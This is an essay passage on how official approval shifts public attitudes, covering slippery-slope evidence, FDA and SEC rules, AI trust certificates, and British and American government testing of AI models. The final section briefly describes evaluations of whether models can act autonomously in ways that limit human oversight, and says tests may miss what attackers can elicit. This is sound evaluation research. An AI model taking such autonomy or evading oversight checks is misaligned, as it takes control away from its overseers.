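In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began viewed the ban more favourably than people surveyed on the Tuesday before. In Ontario, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would soon forbid it. When surveyed again after the law took effect, they gave lower estimates of their past smoking in those places, as if to convince themselves that they weren't losing much. Smokers whose second survey came just before the law took effect didn't revise their estimates.

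The third study covered Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. Laurin surveyed Americans twice beforehand and once in the three days afterwards. Their attitudes to his presidency improved after it began, including among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

These findings support the first link but count against Volokh's explanation of it. The authorities had approved the bottle ban and the smoking law before either survey, so anyone using the is-ought heuristic already had that evidence. The only new fact between surveys was that the rules had taken effect. People who came to like them that week weren't learning from the legislature's judgement, and they had hardly had time to learn from the results.

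Like existence bias, rationalisation gives people little reason to welcome the next step. A San Franciscan who has come to accept the bottle ban may still oppose a ban on plastic cups. But if the city passes that ban anyway, the same process should help people accept it too. A series of measures could therefore gain acceptance one at a time, each after it took effect, without any of them raising support for the next. Unless examined closely, this pattern would look just like an attitude-altering slope.

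The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that attitudes moved less after the same-sex marriage ruling than after *Roe*, and that the strength of rationalisation may depend on the issue and on people's needs. People also have to deal with bottles and smoking areas in daily life, whereas a heterosexual opponent of same-sex marriage can go on much as before and so has less to rationalise.

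### From medical to recreational cannabis

Cannabis is a more direct test of the second link, because medical use (step A) and recreational use (step B) are separate proposals that voters often considered years apart. California legalised medical use in 1996. Colorado and Washington became the first states to legalise recreational use in 2012, after allowing medical use for more than a decade. Support for legalising marijuana in Gallup polls rose from about 25% in the mid-1990s to 58% in 2013 and 70% in 2023.

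Opponents of medical marijuana laws had warned that the laws would "send the wrong message". Shereen Khatapoush and Denise Hallfors (2004) took that phrase as the title of an early study, which used surveys from 1995 to 1999 to compare young people in California with those in other states. Some attitudes to marijuana changed over those years, but use didn't increase, so the study gives little support to the fear that medical laws quickly lead to more drug-taking. It provides less evidence about the political slope, because people can become more willing to legalise a drug without wanting to use it.

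Later research on perceived risk has had mixed results. Katherine Keyes and colleagues (2016) found that 13- and 14-year-olds became more likely to see marijuana as harmful after their states legalized it for medical use. Perhaps they inferred that it was a medicine, and so meant for sick people. But Joseph Schuermeyer and colleagues (2014) found that after the number of medical dispensaries in Colorado began growing rapidly in 2009, people there came to see marijuana as less risky than people in states without medical marijuana laws did.

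Colorado had legalised medical cannabis in 2000, so the timing suggests that people were responding more to the dispensaries than to the vote. People who pass a dispensary on the high street can see that the trade is ordinary, and perhaps that its customers seem fine. That is closer to learning from experience than to deferring to an official approval.

The most direct evidence on support for legalising cannabis comes from Jacob Felson, Amy Adamczyk and Christopher Thomas (2019), in *How and Why Have Attitudes about Cannabis Legalization Changed So Much?* They found that support had risen among most groups of Americans, across age, religion and party, and that legalisation in one state hadn't changed attitudes in neighbouring ones. To explain the rise, they pointed instead to declining religious affiliation, less support for punishment and newspapers' growing attention to the drug's medical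 uses.

That last explanation is compatible with a slippery slope. Medical laws gave journalists a reason to write about patients instead of traffickers, and readers in every state could see those articles. If that explanation is right, the laws might have affected opinion everywhere at once, which a comparison between states would miss. But medical use was already popular in 1999, when only a handful of states allowed it. In a Gallup poll that year, 73% of Americans said they would vote to let doctors prescribe marijuana. Stories about patients may have produced both the medical laws and the later support for recreational use.

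The medical laws could also have helped bring about recreational legalisation without changing what anyone thought was right. They created growers and shopkeepers with money to spend on the next campaign, and a licensing system that a state could expand cheaply. Volokh calls these mechanisms political power and cost-lowering slopes. The order of events in Colorado and Washington fits them as well as it fits an attitude-altering slope.

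### From same-sex marriage to polygamy

In 2005, Volokh concluded that same-sex marriage would raise the chance of legal polygamy "from minuscule to merely very small". The attitude-altering part of his argument concerned tradition. People who oppose polygamy can say that marriage has always joined one man and one woman. Once they accept that tradition isn't a good enough reason to reject same-sex marriage, they can't rely on it as easily against polygamy and need other arguments, such as likely harm to women and children.

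He also described how the law could slide without anyone changing their mind. Suppose any change needs 60% of the vote, and voters rank three rules: traditional marriage only, both traditional and same-sex marriage, or marriage between any number of people.

| Order of preference, from best to worst | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Traditional, same-sex, any number | 10% |
| Traditional, any number, same-sex | 30% |
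| Same-sex, traditional, any number | 15% |
| Same-sex, any number, traditional | 15% |
| Any number, same-sex, traditional | 30% |

A proposal to move straight from traditional marriage to marriage between any number of people gets 45% and fails. A proposal to allow same-sex marriage gets 60% and passes. A later proposal to extend marriage to any number of people also gets 60%, because the second group in the table now supports it. These voters like traditional marriage best, but if the law allows same-sex marriage, they think it should treat polygamists equally. Volokh calls this an equality slippery slope.

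The shares are invented. Every voter keeps the same ranking throughout, so distinguishing this slope from an attitude-altering one would require a survey that asked about polygamy itself before and after the first step.

Gallup has asked Americans about polygamy since 2003, though about its morality rather than its legality. The share who called it morally acceptable was 7% in 2003, 6% in 2005 and 7% in 2010, then rose to 16% in May 2015, 20% in 2020 and 23% in 2022. Support for same-sex marriage was rising over much of the same period, so at first sight Volokh's mechanism seems to have had a stronger effect than he expected.

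Part of the rise may come from the wording. In 2005 Gallup asked about a husband with more than one wife. In 2011 it began asking about a married person with more than one spouse, and the figure rose from 7% to 11% in one year. The new wording also covers a woman with two husbands, and may remind people less of isolated religious communities in which older men marry teenage girls.

The timing doesn't fit especially well either. Acceptance was flat for six years after Massachusetts allowed same-sex marriage in 2004. More than half of the total rise came before the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, and acceptance was still only 17% two years after it. If national approval had a strong and fairly quick effect, acceptance should have jumped after 2015. A slower effect is still possible, since many states had already legalised same-sex marriage by then and people may take years to absorb a principle.

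Americans also became more accepting of sex and of having children outside marriage, and fewer belonged to a church. Television series such as *Big Love* and *Sister Wives* portrayed polygamous families sympathetically. Any of these could have raised acceptance of polygamy and same-sex marriage together. If acceptance of polygamy rose first in the states that legalised same-sex marriage first, that would be better evidence that the law was responsible, but Gallup's samples of about a thousand people are too small to show whether it did.

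The law has changed much less than opinion. No American state recognises plural marriage. In 2020 Utah reduced bigamy between consenting adults from a felony to an infraction, roughly the level of a traffic offence. The bill's sponsor argued that fear of prosecution was stopping people in polygamous communities from reporting abuse, an argument that doesn't depend on same-sex marriage. A federal judge had struck down part of Utah's earlier law in 2013, relying on a Supreme Court decision that protected gay sex, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2016 because prosecutors no longer threatened to bring a case.

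Somerville, Massachusetts, offers a clearer example of the slide. In 2020 its city council was drafting a rule to let unmarried couples register as domestic partners. One member asked why the rule should cover only two people, nobody had a good answer, and the council changed it to allow more. Neighbouring Cambridge passed a similar rule the following year. The principle behind recognising couples did seem to lead people to accept a further step. But these are local registrations with limited benefits, in two of the most liberal cities in the country, and Somerville's councillors extended their rule before it had passed.

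Volokh's doubts that polygamy could win political support have held up better than warnings of a rapid slide. He thought polygamists would lack the allies who had helped gay people, because most polygamists lived apart in small communities, while gay Americans had friends and relatives throughout society. He also expected opposition from religious conservatives, and from feminists because polygamy usually gives one man several wives. Public acceptance of polygamy has risen substantially, from 7% to 23%, but that still gives legislators little reason to act.

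### When opinion moves the other way

An approval can also reduce the demand for more of the same. Christopher Wlezien (1995) compared the public to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat*. People want a certain amount of government activity, as you might want a room at a certain temperature. When the government does more, the gap between what they want and what they have gets smaller, so they ask for less of an increase. If it goes too far, they ask for a cut. In symbols:

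demand for more = preferred level − actual level

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about defence and social spending, and found that support for more spending fell after spending rose. This can happen alongside an attitude-altering slope, even though the two look like opposites. In an attitude-altering slope, a policy change raises the level people prefer, which stays the same in the basic model.

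Suppose a city has 40 red-light cameras and a resident would like 70. The city raises the number to 60 (step A), and its decision persuades her that 80 would be better. She now wants 20 more cameras instead of 30, so a pollster who asked whether the city had too few would find her less dissatisfied than before. But suppose the next proposal is for 90 cameras (step B). She would have preferred 60 to 90 when her ideal was 70, but now that her ideal is 80, she prefers 90 because it is closer. Step A has led her to support step B, even though she wants fewer additional cameras than she did at the start.

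So if people want "less" after an expansion, that doesn't show that the expansion didn't change their attitudes. To test for a slippery slope, researchers need to ask about a fixed further step, in the same words, before and after the expansion. Most long-running spending surveys instead ask whether the government is doing too much or too little, a question suited only to testing the thermostat.

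The thermostat should work best where policy can be raised or lowered by degrees and people notice which way it is going. Mary Layton Atkinson, Elizabeth Coggins, James Stimson and Frank Baumgartner (2021) argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostat describes issues on which the main parties disagree about how much government should do, such as spending and regulation. On the equality of social groups, including women's roles and gay rights, they find that opinion has tended to move steadily in one direction for decades, whichever party is in power. It is difficult to have "too much" same-sex marriage in the way a country can have too much defence spending. Once same-sex marriage is legal, its supporters have what they wanted and no reason to turn against it.

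Backlash is a stronger claim than the thermostat, because it means that people come to dislike the measure itself. Researchers have rarely found it in American opinion as a whole, though many commentators expected gay rights rulings to cause it. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments with a survey around the Supreme Court's two gay rights decisions of June 2013. The researchers questioned more than 2,400 people early that month and again after the rulings, according to UCI News (*Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*). They found no significant turn against gay people, even in groups that seemed likely to react badly. Flores and Barclay also saw minimal signs of backlash, and the Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) summarises their result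 as no large or lasting negative reaction.

This may be consistent with the rise in bias that Ofosu and colleagues found in the last 15 states. The 2013 decisions required the federal government to recognise marriages that states had already allowed, and cleared the way for same-sex marriages to resume in California. Someone in Alabama could disapprove of those decisions and still live under the same state law, whereas the 2015 ruling changed that law. A reaction limited to those states could also disappear in a national average, particularly in a sample as small as Tankard and Paluck's.

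There is some evidence of backlash even among people whom a decision didn't bind. A large survey happened to be under way in Israel when news of the American ruling arrived. *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020) found that Israelis interviewed after the news were more hostile to homosexuality than those interviewed before it. Turnbull-Dugarte calls this anticipatory backlash. Israelis may have seen the ruling as a sign of what was coming to their own country. Similarly, the religious workers in Chen and Yeh's experiment grew more conservative while concluding that society was becoming more liberal.

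Those Israelis were in a sense making a slippery slope argument. They had learned that another country had taken a step, thought their own might follow, and became more opposed to the step. An approval can therefore move opinion in both directions at once, by reassuring people who have no strong view and alarming those who already object. Volokh cites a 1987 study by Thomas Marshall, which found that some Supreme Court decisions moved opinion towards the Court's position, some moved it away, and others had no effect.

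Political backlash can also happen without anyone changing their mind. After a gay rights victory, organisations that oppose it can raise money, put measures on the ballot and get existing opponents to vote. Journalists see angry crowds and lost elections and conclude that the public has turned against gay rights, even though a survey taken at the same time may show that opinion hasn't changed or is still moving towards the law. It is just as easy to mistake a law's entrenchment for growing public support, when its opponents may only have stopped fighting it.

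*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a research review, concludes that these laws have generally been accompanied by greater public support for the rights of sexual minorities. Same-sex marriage may be an unusually favourable case, though. Opinion was already moving towards it, its benefits were easy to see once couples had married, and it took little away from most people who had opposed it. A legal change that goes against the trend in opinion, as *Dobbs* did, or whose drawbacks people feel before its benefits, has fewer of these advantages.

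## What people take an approval or certificate to mean

How much an approval changes people's views of things it didn't cover depends largely on what they think was checked. If you think a regulator has tested a product for everything that could go wrong, its approval will reassure you even about uses the regulator never considered. Polls from before and after a change in the law can show that support for the change grew, but pollsters rarely ask what people think the lawmakers checked.

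The question is older in medicine and finance than in AI, and regulators in both fields have rules meant to prevent misunderstandings.

### What Americans think FDA approval guarantees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. An approved drug may still help only a little or have serious side effects, but many Americans don't know this. In 2011 the doctors Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published a trial with 2,944 adults from a national research panel. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

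The FDA's record isn't good enough to support the first belief, which assumes that the FDA never approves a weak drug. If that were true, approval would be conclusive, with an infinite likelihood ratio. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) recounts that the anti-inflammatory drug Vioxx reached $2.4 billion in sales by 2003, before its maker withdrew it because it was associated with heart attacks and strokes. The FDA also approves some drugs because they improve a measurement such as cholesterol, but improving the measurement doesn't always make people healthier.

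Schwartz and Woloshin tested whether a short explanation would improve people's choices. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one with evidence that it reduced heart attacks and one with evidence only that it lowered cholesterol. They also chose between a new heartburn drug and one that the FDA had approved eight years earlier. For each pair, the researchers randomly gave people no explanation, an explanation, or an explanation with advice on what kind of drug to ask for.

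| What participants read | Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | Chose the older heartburn drug |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59% | 34% |
| Explanation | 71% | 53% |
| Explanation and advice | 71% | 53% |

The explanations were very short. The one for the heartburn drugs was "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs", and adding advice to it made no difference to people's choices. Most of the improvement seems to have come from people who understood the point. The share of participants who both chose the older heartburn drug and thought it was safer was 26% without an explanation and about 40% with one. That difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase in people choosing the older drug.

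The choices were hypothetical, and people made them just after reading the explanation. A better choice also doesn't show that someone has stopped overestimating what approval means, because they could learn that older drugs have longer track records and still believe that the FDA approves only excellent drugs.

The trial dealt with drugs in their approved uses, so it is evidence about step A. The medical counterpart of step B is off-label use, in which a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a condition the FDA hasn't approved it for. This is legal in the United States and often sensible. But a patient who remembers that a drug is "FDA-approved", but not that the approval was for epilepsy, might assume the FDA had also checked whether it works for migraine.

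### Rules against claiming an endorsement

American law has long tried to stop sellers from presenting an official step as an endorsement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must generally first register them with what is now the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's staff may check whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know, but they don't judge whether the shares are worth buying. Registration doesn't mean that the SEC has approved the shares or found the company's statements accurate, and the Act makes it illegal to tell a buyer otherwise. Companies must also print a notice to this effect at the front of the prospectus, the document that describes the shares to investors.

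The FDA has a similar rule for medical devices. For many kinds of device, a company can get clearance to sell a new one by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which usually takes much less evidence than full approval. FDA regulations state that clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that uses its clearance to create that impression breaks the law.

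These rules restrict what sellers say, so they can't do much about conclusions that buyers reach for themselves. A company may truthfully advertise a device as "FDA cleared", and many buyers probably don't know how that differs from "FDA approved". The rules also address only the mistake of thinking an agency has endorsed something when it hasn't. Investors can learn from the notice on a prospectus that the SEC hasn't vouched for the shares. A similar notice wouldn't have helped the people in the drug trial, who were right that the FDA had approved the drugs but overestimated how good a drug has to be to get approved.

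People can also misread an accurate seal without any encouragement from the seller. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops that met certain standards for business practices and security. Consumers took the seal as a sign that the products were good. This comes close to the second link, because approval of one thing raised people's expectations of something else that nobody had checked. The inference could be partly reasonable, though, since a shop that is careful with card numbers may also be careful about what it sells.

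### A certified financial adviser

Government institutes that test AI models now attach disclaimers to their results. An experiment by Tausch and colleagues with 520 people in Germany offers some evidence on whether a disclaimer changes how people read an AI certificate. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank to invest. For most, the adviser was an AI system called FinBot. Some of these participants were told nothing about its quality. Others read that TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars, had certified that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". A third group read that computers had checked a mathematical proof that FinBot worked correctly.

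| Adviser | Trust before the result (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| FinBot, proved correct | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and in the sum invested between the three versions of FinBot were not statistically significant. Everyone who saw the certificate also saw the disclaimer, so the experiment can't show what the certificate would have done alone, or whether the disclaimer cancelled it out. The result for the mathematical proof is a reason to doubt that explanation. The proof's disclaimer concerned only standards and processes, and participants read that FinBot's correct functioning was guaranteed, yet they did not trust it significantly more than a FinBot they knew nothing about. They may not have taken in the information, or may not have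 cared much about imaginary money.

The quality information did make people feel they understood FinBot better. They rated their own understanding at 2.95 out of 5 with no information, 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof, although only the proof differed significantly from no information. People who feel they understand a system may be more willing to predict how it would behave in a new role, even if they have learned only that somebody checked it.

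At the end, half the participants learned that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half learned that it had lost 3% a year. The researchers told them that market conditions were partly responsible, but people still rated the adviser as much more dependable after a gain (4.91 out of 7) than after a loss (3.42). This single result affected their opinion of the adviser far more than a certificate or a proof did. It looks like the start of Volokh's erroneous evaluation slope, because people gave the adviser credit for a favourable market.

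### Trust in AI systems with a seal

Other experiments have found that certificates raise trust considerably. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people saw an AI system with or without a label for "trustworthy AI". The first two asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used a system called MyJob to decide whom to interview.

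In the first study, with 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, the label raised ratings of MyJob's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, ratings of its goodwill and integrity by 0.84, and people's intention to use it by 1.10. In the second study, with 232 people, a plain label raised competence ratings by 2.06 points. A longer label, listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group, raised them by 2.63.

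The third experiment is the best guide to the size of the effect, because its 846 participants were broadly representative of the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The longer label raised their competence ratings by only about 0.8 points, from 4.27 to 5.06. The comparison group had also read that such labels exist and that the system they were shown hadn't received one, which should have made the gap wider than in the earlier experiments. An effect of more than two points therefore seems unlikely to hold for the general public.

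Even the smaller figure may be somewhat too high. Participants read that experts had verified a system as trustworthy, and moments later rated how much they trusted it. Some may have been repeating what they had just read, as may also have happened in the experiments that asked whether a legal act was "permissible".

Earlier studies had conflicting results. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people representative of the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing illness. They rated how much they would trust each system, learned about a certification label, and then rated the same systems again as if the systems had received it. Trust and willingness to use the systems both rose, particularly for high-stakes uses. But between the two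 ratings, the researchers asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so many could probably tell what the second rating was for.

In contrast, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems (*In seal we trust?*). Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that had issued the seal. Volokh would expect this result. It fits the idea that people treat approval as evidence better than the experiments on laws did, because in those experiments even a totalitarian government's rules changed people's judgements. A seal also has no legal force, so people can't be responding to a duty to obey it. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to trust an institution, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as being more willing to trust experts.

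One suggested explanation for the conflicting results is that a label can reassure people about a system they are unsure of but adds little to one they already trust. That fits the Swiss survey, where average trust before the label was 49 out of 100 for high-stakes uses and 67 for low-stakes ones. It doesn't fit the British experiment, where de Almeida and colleagues found that the label worked about equally well for a system that screened job applicants and one that recommended songs. They suggest that people may assume the certifier has already accounted for the higher risk. If so, people are inferring a broader justification than the real one.

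### What people think the certifier checked

Before their survey, Scharowski et al. interviewed 12 people about what the Digital Trust Label meant to them. A Swiss foundation developed the label for digital services in general. Auditors check a product against 35 criteria in four categories: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction.

Of the 12 interviewees, 11 roughly understood what the security criteria covered, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that well. That category includes a ban on price discrimination based on people's data, which would be hard to guess from the name. One interviewee dismissed the four categories as "blah blah blah" and admitted that they often don't read such text.

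Some interviewees noticed that the label didn't cover how often an AI system is right. One wanted the certifier to confirm that a system had been correct 99% of the time, and some worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". Someone who sees the logo on a website for two seconds may assume that "certified" means "accurate", because they are much less likely to notice the omission than people asked to think about the label for an hour.

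Experts and lay people also read certificates differently. Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 experts and 15 lay people for a 2026 study, according to OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*. The lay people saw certification more positively and treated it as a clear sign that they could trust a system. The experts said their trust would depend on how rigorous the certification process was. The experts' approach is more careful but takes specialist knowledge, so rational ignorance would predict the same difference.

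The two groups also disagreed about how often certifiers should recheck a system. The experts wanted a check after each update, whereas the lay people preferred an annual one. Annual checks make sense for a car, which changes slowly, but a developer can change an AI system overnight. If an update lets an email assistant send messages that it used to leave for the user to approve, the product might keep its annual certificate for months after becoming more autonomous.

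### Who issues the certificate

If trust in the issuer matters, a government's certificate may influence people more than a company's. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked a representative sample of 404 people in Britain how far they would approve of a given body certifying AI. The researchers told all participants that the body would test systems against the same international standards, so that they would judge only the certifier. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial certifier and 4.17 for companies certifying themselves.

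The government scored significantly higher than commercial certifiers and self-certifying companies, but its lead over non-governmental organisations could have been due to chance. It had an advantage only in health and public safety, and people had no clear preference for who certifies AI that allocates social housing or sets insurance prices. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain partly because trust in government was lower there than elsewhere in Europe, so governments in other countries might score higher.

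People rated outside commercial certifiers almost exactly the same as companies that certify themselves. An independent check ought to be better evidence than a company's own statement, unless the certifier depends on the company's fees and passes nearly everything. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that many participants didn't understand the difference. If they are right, people may also confuse a government test with a developer's announcement that its product meets government standards.

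The experts and lay people interviewed both preferred independent organisations, thought well of government agencies and had little faith in private companies. OwnYourAI reports that lay people associated government agencies with laws and consumer protection. That association could lead them to read more into a government certificate than its issuer intended, for example that someone is legally responsible if the system fails.

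Both studies surveyed people on who should certify AI, but didn't measure how much a certificate from each body would change their minds. The certificates in the Swiss, British and German trust experiments came from foundations and a testing company rather than public bodies. A government certificate would probably have a larger effect than those experiments found on people who trust the government, and may have a smaller effect on people who don't.

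### After people use the system

A certificate should matter less once people have evidence of their own. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a 2026 experiment in which Wischnewski and other researchers tested this with 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Before using the system, people who believed it was certified trusted it more (an average of 3.53, against 3.19 for an uncertified system) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87).

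After people had used the system, certification no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The system's reliability mattered most. If a certified system made many mistakes, people felt more let down than they did by an uncertified one, and so trusted it less. This backlash gives developers a reason not to exaggerate what a certificate means.

The certificate also had a benefit. Among people who used an unreliable system, those who thought it was certified were better at following its advice when it was right. People who see a system fail can easily start to ignore it altogether, and believing it was certified may have kept some of them from doing so.

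People can learn from experience in this way only if they can see when the system is wrong. The participants used it repeatedly and found out how well it performed. Someone who applies for a job or a benefit usually receives one decision and can't tell whether the system treated other applicants correctly. Most voters won't have used the system when they form an opinion about it, so the certificate may remain their main evidence for years.

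### Uncertified systems and wider uses

In the British experiment, de Almeida and colleagues also tested whether a label on one system affects trust in another. Participants rated two systems in turn, such as MyJob and a similar system for university admissions. For one group, only the first system had a label, and for the other group, neither did.

| Rating (1 to 7) | First system, with label | First system, no label | Second system, after a labelled one | Second system, after an unlabelled one |
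|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

People who had seen a labelled system thought the unlabelled one was less competent and were less willing to use it, by about 0.3 points in each case. The small difference in ratings of goodwill and integrity could have been due to chance.

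Trust in the second system fell, presumably because the first system's label gave people a higher standard to compare it with. This counts against one kind of attitude-altering slope, in which certifying one AI system leads people to think that AI in general has passed inspection, since that belief would have raised their trust in the second system. The effect might be weaker outside the experiment, because the researchers stated explicitly that the second system "has not received a certification label". Companies don't advertise that their products are uncertified, and people may not notice that a logo is missing.

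But step B often involves the same system doing more. Suppose a certifier approves MyJob for choosing whom to interview, and an employer later uses it to choose whom to hire, without any interviews. The product still has its label, so the contrast between labelled and unlabelled products that lowered trust in the British experiment would be missing. An applicant who sees the logo can't easily tell that the certifier examined only the earlier use, so the higher trust that the label created could carry over to the new one.

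The experiments measured how much people trusted a certified system for a stated purpose and, in one case, how much they trusted a different system. The researchers did not test whether official approval of one step makes the next seem acceptable. They also did not test whether certifying an AI system makes people more willing to let it act with less human supervision, which is the main question about AI and autonomy.

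The robo-adviser experiment came closest, since participants decided how much money to give FinBot, a system that would invest it autonomously. The certificate made no significant difference to the amount. But FinBot was equally autonomous in every version, so the experiment measured how much money people would entrust to it, not how much autonomy they would accept. Someone might entrust more money to a certified adviser but still insist on approving each trade.

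Research on delegating decisions to AI gives another reason for doubt. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people do tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, people could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Showing people each system's accuracy helped them avoid the poor ones but didn't make them delegate more often overall. Even people who saw full quality information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% of what they could have earned by always delegating.

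If certificates work the same way as accuracy scores, they will mainly affect which system people choose, and have less effect on how much they let it do. But an accuracy score is a poor substitute for an official approval, because it describes performance without suggesting that anyone in authority thinks people ought to delegate.

A certificate could also increase an AI system's autonomy without anyone proposing it. If the clerk in the benefits office checks the AI assistant's letters less carefully because the assistant is certified, more of its work goes out without real supervision, even though the rules haven't changed. Wischnewski and her co-researchers found some support for this: people who hadn't yet used the system were less vigilant when it was certified. But the difference was small, and certification had no direct effect on vigilance once people had used the system.

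The experts in the 2026 interviews thought that in fields such as medicine, certifiers should assess how well the human and the AI perform together. A certificate based on such a test would be good evidence about an AI that advises a doctor, but weak evidence about the same AI working alone, because the doctor may have been catching its mistakes. The longer label in the British experiment lists human oversight among its seven requirements, so someone who read it closely would have grounds to object if the doctor were removed, unlike someone who saw only the words "trustworthy AI".

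Researchers could test this by telling people that an agency had certified the letter-drafting assistant, then asking whether it should be allowed to send letters by itself. Half the participants would also read that the agency had tested it only with a clerk checking every letter. If the certificate increased support for unsupervised use only among people who hadn't read this, they would have been misreading the certificate, and an explanation as short as the ones in the drug trial might prevent the mistake. If support rose in both groups, the cause would be something else, perhaps a general trust in anything the agency has been involved with, and a clearer certificate wouldn't help much.

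## Government testing of AI models and how it is read

Governments that test AI models have mostly avoided saying that any model is safe. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to examine the most advanced models. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said its tests were not meant to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. American officials have made similar denials, but they, along with companies and journalists there, have also described government testing as approval.

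The British document also predicted that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" by making AI safer. The two statements are compatible, because people have good reason to use AI more if testers find faults and developers fix them. But some people may use it more simply because they have heard that a government institute tests it, and a government that wants adoption has little incentive to correct them.

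After about a year of testing, the institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* why it still didn't issue certificates. It judged the science "too nascent" to give confident assurances that a system is safe, and described a test as a "snapshot" of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable.

### What the British tests can show

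In its first year, the institute focused on four areas: misuse, such as help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks; effects on society, such as manipulation; the strength of a model's safeguards; and autonomous systems.

To test autonomy, the institute connects a model to software tools and sees how well it completes long tasks by itself. In one kind of task, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The testers want to know whether AI systems can act alone "in ways that might limit human oversight", so a high score is a warning. It shows only that the model can do more without help, including more harm. Someone who hears that the government "tested the model's autonomy" before its release could easily think this was like a driving test, in which learners do well by showing that they can be trusted alone on the road.

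The institute also planned to test some models much more thoroughly than others.

| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2 | Tailor their methods to the model, devise new attacks and bring in some experts | One to two weeks |
| 3 | Have experts probe the model fully, and sometimes measure how much it helps people with a task | Several weeks |

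A worrying result in one tier of testing triggers the next. The institute presented these tiers as an ideal it was working towards, and it didn't yet know how often a light test would miss a danger that a thorough one would catch. So "tested by the government" could mean a few days of automated questions or several weeks of work by specialists, and the public would have trouble finding out which.

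Even thorough tests may not reveal everything a model can do. Users can bring out new abilities with better prompts, extra training or additional software, and the institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match a determined attacker. If testers can't get a model to do something dangerous, they may not have found the right method.

Suppose testers detect a dangerous ability in 60% of the models that have it, and never report one that isn't there. Every harmless model then gets a clean result, but so do 40% of dangerous ones, which makes a clean result 2.5 times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. If you thought a model had a 50% chance of being harmless, a clean result should raise that to about 71%. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than most people would expect from a certificate.

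A test also goes out of date when the product changes. The institute suggested testing again after significant updates, including when a developer links a model to new tools such as web search or other software. By the institute's reasoning, a test of the benefits office's drafting assistant wouldn't cover a later version that is connected to the email system and can send its own letters.

### The American order

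In the United States, testing is officially voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order deals mainly with cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

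The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These organisations get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure, and the public may have to wait longer. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

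The government considers a model above the NSA's threshold unusually capable in cybersecurity, and therefore potentially dangerous, so the threshold isn't a pass mark. A model could fall below it and still be bad at almost anything else. For example, the benefits office's assistant might be poor at hacking and still send thousands of people the wrong decision.

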